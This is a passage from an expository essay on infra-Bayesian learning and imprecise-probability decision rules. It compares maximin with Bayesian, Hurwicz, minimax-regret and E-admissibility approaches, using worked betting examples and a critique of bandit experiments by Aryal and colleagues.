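The last answer is the most convincing, because it treats the weights as a choice about which hypotheses to learn quickly.

### How much detail a useful hypothesis needs

Supporters of incomplete hypotheses hope that they make learning feasible in a world too complicated to describe in full. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities are fairly accurate for the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, while a set of distributions covers the behaviour of the people around it.

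Other learners are particularly hard to describe with complete hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a strategy able to learn against every strategy in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob's strategy is outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false, though a partial description of him could still be true.

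A sceptic can object that useful incomplete hypotheses would also have to be infeasibly detailed. Regret bounds alone don't settle this, because they limit how far the learner falls short of a guarantee, not how good the guarantee is. In the traffic example, a city could have no regret with respect to the first hypothesis while its drivers wait for 500 minutes a day. To guarantee 167 minutes, the list had to include a hypothesis about the total number of trips. A real city has thousands of crossings, so a list of hypotheses that guaranteed tolerable traffic might be very long.

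The best reply is that a hypothesis needs detail only about what affects the reward. The second traffic hypothesis doesn't explain why people choose the beach or the cinema, and the city would gain nothing from an explanation that didn't improve its settings. This example shows that a useful hypothesis can be much simpler than the world it describes, but not that most real problems have such a hypothesis, and these theorems don't address that question.

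The theorems show that incomplete hypotheses need not slow learning. Linear robust bandits have the same √T rate as ordinary ones, and some partial concepts can be learned only because they are left partial. But hypotheses that leave more open can make each observation less informative, as the inequalities in a hundred dimensions do. Whether learning is feasible depends on both the form of the hypotheses and how much they leave open.

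### What each guarantee covers

The methods promise different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Method | What must be true | What the learner gets | Speed | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | The true process is on the list | Correct forecasts of the whole future | Excess log loss below a fixed limit | Must run every hypothesis |
| Solomonoff's normalised mixture | Some bits follow a computable rule | Correct forecasts of those bits | Bounded sum of squared errors | Impossible to compute |
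| Specialists | Nothing | Forecasts nearly as good as each specialist's when it is awake | Excess log loss below a fixed limit | One weight per specialist on a finite list |
| Kosoy's 2017 forecaster | An incomplete hypothesis on the list | Forecasts that approach that hypothesis | No known rate | No general algorithm |
| Agnostic learning | Nothing | Nearly the reward of the best policy in a class | √T for a small number of arms | Often intractable for large classes |
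| Linear robust bandits | An incomplete hypothesis on the list | At least nearly the reward that hypothesis guarantees | √T, up to logarithms | Polynomial for balls, NP-hard for some close variants |

Only the last two rows concern reward. An agnostic learner needs no true hypothesis, but it must compete with policies chosen in hindsight, which is often impossible when there are many policies. A robust learner can handle infinitely many arms if its list contains a true hypothesis whose worst-case reward is worth achieving.

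## Whether planning for the worst case costs too much

A learner that plans for the worst case can count on the reward its true hypothesis guarantees, but much more may be available. Critics object that the most pessimistic completion of a hypothesis then determines the learner's choices, however far-fetched that completion is. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the next odd-numbered bit is a one. A learner whose only hypothesis is the repeated-bits hypothesis won't pay even a penny for the ticket, even after a thousand ones in a row, because some completion makes the next odd-numbered bit a zero.

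*Maximin*, the rule that picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value, can also lead to bets that don't look cautious. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* illustrates this with a game. A player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| Box | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% chance of winning $99,300, otherwise lose $1,000 (average gain $3) | Win $2 |
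| 2 | 1% chance of winning $99,500, otherwise lose $1,000 (average gain $5) | Win $10 |

If the player has no probabilities for the boxes, the worst case for either drawer is box 1. Drawer A is worth $3 there and drawer B only $2, so the player opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. A Bayesian would open drawer B unless box 1 had a probability above 5/6. The essay concludes that a player who follows the rule guards against uncertainty about the boxes but gambles freely on every other kind.

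A Bayesian who knew the box was box 1 would also open drawer A, so the losses are not a special fault of maximin. The essay's remedy for people who dread losing $1,000 is to count that loss as worse than its dollar value, which works for Bayesian and maximin players alike. The game shows that maximin protects the player's average result rather than the result of a single game, and how much a decision depends on which uncertainties get probabilities.

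In another of the essay's examples, a tennis match between two very unequal players is already over, and the bettor has no idea which of them was stronger. A bookie offers a billion to one on whichever player the bettor names. Maximin seems to require turning this down, because either bet loses in the worst case, but that holds only if the bettor can't randomise. A bettor who picks the player by tossing a coin has an even chance of winning whoever won the match, since the toss can't affect a finished match, so the bet's expected value is enormous even in the worst case.

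### Giving dire hypotheses a small weight

The main defence is that infra-Bayesian hypotheses have prior weights. The gambler who gave a weight of 5% to a possible meteor strike could ignore it, because no choice of slot machine helps against a meteor. The gambler could also ignore a hypothesis on which everything turns out wonderfully whatever they do.

The case is harder if some action would still be worth taking before a disaster. Suppose the gambler can play the machines or phone home. Playing is worth 10 on an ordinary evening and nothing if the meteor strikes, while phoning is worth 2 on an ordinary evening and 1 if it strikes. With the 5% weight, playing is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and phoning is worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, so the gambler plays. The dire hypothesis changes the choice only if its weight exceeds 8/9. If the gambler instead puts the ordinary evening and the meteor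 into one set without weights and plans for the worst case, only the meteor counts, so the gambler phones home every evening.

So the defence works when a dire hypothesis has a low weight and there is little to gain by acting on it, but it doesn't ensure that the weight stays low. In the example with the certain 60p, the empty hypothesis kept its share after any number of matching pairs, so the learner kept avoiding a good bet.

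The prior can also include more hopeful hypotheses, such as that each odd-numbered bit is a one with probability at least 0.6. If this is true, a 50p ticket earns at least 10p on average. A learner with low regret for this hypothesis has to buy some tickets, but it can stop if they keep losing. Such a learner refuses good bets for ever only if none of its hypotheses captures what makes them good.

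*a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes an adversary called Murphy, who knows the learner's policy but must obey laws that the learner has to discover. This is less pessimistic than assuming Murphy can do anything, but the resulting guarantee can still be weak.

For example, take a sequence with a zero at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1 and a one everywhere else, so that every fourth bit is a zero. If the learner's hypothesis is only that every fourth bit is a zero, and Murphy can foresee its guesses, the learner can guarantee getting a quarter of the bits right. A learner that always guesses one gets about 61% of this sequence right, well above the guarantee, even though it gets every fourth bit wrong.

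The introduction's author would have preferred a proof that the learner gets the fourth bits right. Kosoy thinks overall success matters more than any particular guess, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to predict. That standard is reasonable for a learner that acts for reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner discovers the pattern, as the word "learning" might suggest.

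### Who chooses the set

A credal set can be criticized as arbitrary, just as supporters of credal sets often criticize a Bayesian's prior. If one arm of a bandit pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, maximin selects the second arm because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Someone who thought the first range should start at 0.41 would select the first arm instead. Maximin ignores the upper ends of the ranges, so the choice depends entirely on the lower ends, which are often the numbers people are least able to justify.

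The worst-case rule requires a boundary between uncertainty that gets probabilities and uncertainty that doesn't, and *Knightian uncertainty* argues that there is no principled place to draw it. The essay argues that both kinds are in the mind of the person deciding, so it is a mistake to treat one as a hostile feature of the world. A Bayesian can be just as defensive when there is evidence of an adversary.

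One answer is that a credal set requires a weaker assumption than a prior does. The guarantee holds as long as the true distribution lies somewhere in the set. Someone unsure where the boundary belongs can widen the set and accept a lower guarantee, whereas a Bayesian who spreads an uncertain prior more widely still gets an average that depends on the exact weights. The choice of set is therefore arbitrary in a less dangerous way, but each widening may rule out a profitable action.

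This answer is weaker for infradistributions in general. Any valuation of payoffs that meets a few conditions is equivalent to an infradistribution, so sceptics ask whether infradistributions describe the world or merely restate a taste for caution. Defenders reply that each one describes a guarantee whose level varies with the true distribution. That gives it a meaning, but the facts alone don't determine which guarantee a person should want.

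A learner with limited computing power has good reason to prefer incomplete hypotheses, but this doesn't show that it should choose actions by the worst case a hypothesis allows.

### Other rules for credal sets

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several decision rules using a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The table shows four of his six options. An option's regret under a given distribution is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best option, and the last column gives its largest regret over the set of possible distributions.

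| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| Hedged bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Fixed payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |

Maximin selects the fixed payment, which is worth 0.07 more than the hedged bet if the probability of heads is 0.28 and 0.35 less if it is 0.70. The hedged bet is better whenever the probability is above 0.35, which covers five sixths of the range.

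The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking options by a weighted average of their worst and best cases. With equal weights, the hedged bet ranks first with a score of 2.49, and the fixed payment ranks first only if the worst case gets more than 5/6 of the weight. The weight is one more arbitrary number, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) also finds looking only at the two extremes too restrictive.

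A pessimist with a narrower set of distributions would make the same choice as someone using Hurwicz's rule. In the example, the distribution most favourable to the hedged bet gives heads a probability of 0.70. Averaging every distribution in the set equally with that one narrows the range for heads to between 0.49 and 0.70. Maximin then selects the hedged bet, again with a value of 2.49. The same construction works for other sets and weights, although the narrower set depends on the payoffs. Part of the dispute over pessimism is therefore about how wide the set should be.

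Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, this is the fixed payment. If the bet on tails is removed, the largest regret falls to 0.10 for the hedged bet and 0.45 for the fixed payment, so the rule selects the hedged bet instead. The choice changes because an option that hadn't been selected is gone. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, compares this to a diner ordering chicken, hearing that the fish has run out, and changing to steak. Maximin can't switch in this way, because it gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the others.

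Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, requires an option to be *E-admissible*, meaning that it has the highest expected value under at least one permitted distribution. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is at most 0.4, the hedged bet if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and the bet on heads if it is at least 2/3. The fixed payment, which maximin selects, never has the highest expected value, so it is the only option in the table that is not E-admissible.

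This objection depends on a ban on randomising. Troffaes points out that choosing the bet on tails with probability 20% and the hedged bet with probability 80% beats the fixed payment, because the expected payoff is 2.4 whichever side the coin lands on. A worst-case learner that can randomise would choose this mixture, which is also E-admissible because it ties for best when the probability of heads is 0.4.

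Levi's rule has a different drawback. It leaves three options and gives no way to choose among them. Bradley suggests that this may be unavoidable, and that a rule for sets of probabilities may only be able to reject bad options. He prefers *maximality*, which rejects an option only if a single other option is better under every distribution, so it also keeps the fixed payment. Troffaes notes that under either rule, a smaller set of probabilities never leaves more options open, whereas maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance.

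A learner still has to act, so rules that leave several options open need a further rule to choose among them. Maximin is the natural choice for someone who wants the highest guarantee, but the other rules show that the credal set doesn't impose that preference.

### Two experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents. In their first comparison, the reward probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. These probabilities may change every round, perhaps because an adversary sets them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1.

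Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one corner of the permitted range, and arm 1 is the better choice at some corners. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2. The result therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to worse choices, not that Bayesian agents do worse in general.

The infra-Bayesian agent never learns in this test because it has only one hypothesis, which doesn't connect what happens in one round to what happens in the next. If arm 1 always gave a reward 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, the agent would keep pulling arm 2 and earn 0.3 less per round than it could. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But an agent can learn here without giving up safety. Exp3, the standard agnostic algorithm, would in the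 long run earn nearly as much as the better arm, and even against an adversary it would earn nearly the 0.4 per round that arm 2 guarantees.

In the second experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally gives a reward of -1,000. In a safe world, there is no trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to "safe" and "risky", but has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm. The greedy Bayesian agent has a prior over both the type of world and which arm is which, and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward.

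| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap springs once in a hundred pulls. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median run in the mostly risky worlds contains one such pull. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulls the trapped arm more than sixty times, because it usually takes that many pulls before a disaster changes its beliefs.

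That Bayesian does so badly only because its prior is very wrong. A trap that subtracts 1,000 once in a hundred pulls lowers the average reward by 10, while the better arm's advantage is only 0.4. A Bayesian that knows which arm has this advantage will therefore avoid that arm whenever it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment used a prior of 1% when the true figure was 99%. With a prior split evenly between safe and risky worlds, a greedy Bayesian would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

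In the mostly safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times and lost 0.4 each time. The agent quickly learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it. Only one world in a hundred was risky, so the agent gave up 0.4 per pull to avoid a trap with an expected loss of 0.1 per pull. This kind of regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and Aryal and colleagues concede that their regret bounds remain linear.

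Linear regret doesn't contradict the √T bounds for robust bandits, because Aryal and colleagues measure regret against someone who knows the true world, while the bounds measure it against what the hypothesis guarantees. Under the hypothesis "safe or risky", the agent can guarantee little more than the worse arm's 0.3 per round, and it gets that. The regret of 39.6 comes from leaving the risk without a probability, and a faster learner with the same set would incur it too.

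These tests show that the method runs on a computer and that its caution works as intended. In a separate test, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian when its set contained a single distribution. But Aryal and colleagues built the worlds, the credal sets and the rival priors by hand, and the credal sets always contained the truth. The Bayesian in the trap experiment also had the true world on its list, but with a bad weight. So neither experiment tests the case that motivates incomplete hypotheses, where the true process is too complicated for anyone to list. Testing that case would require a world outside the Bayesian's list, a credal set chosen without knowledge of the world, and a Bayesian rival with a sensible broad prior.
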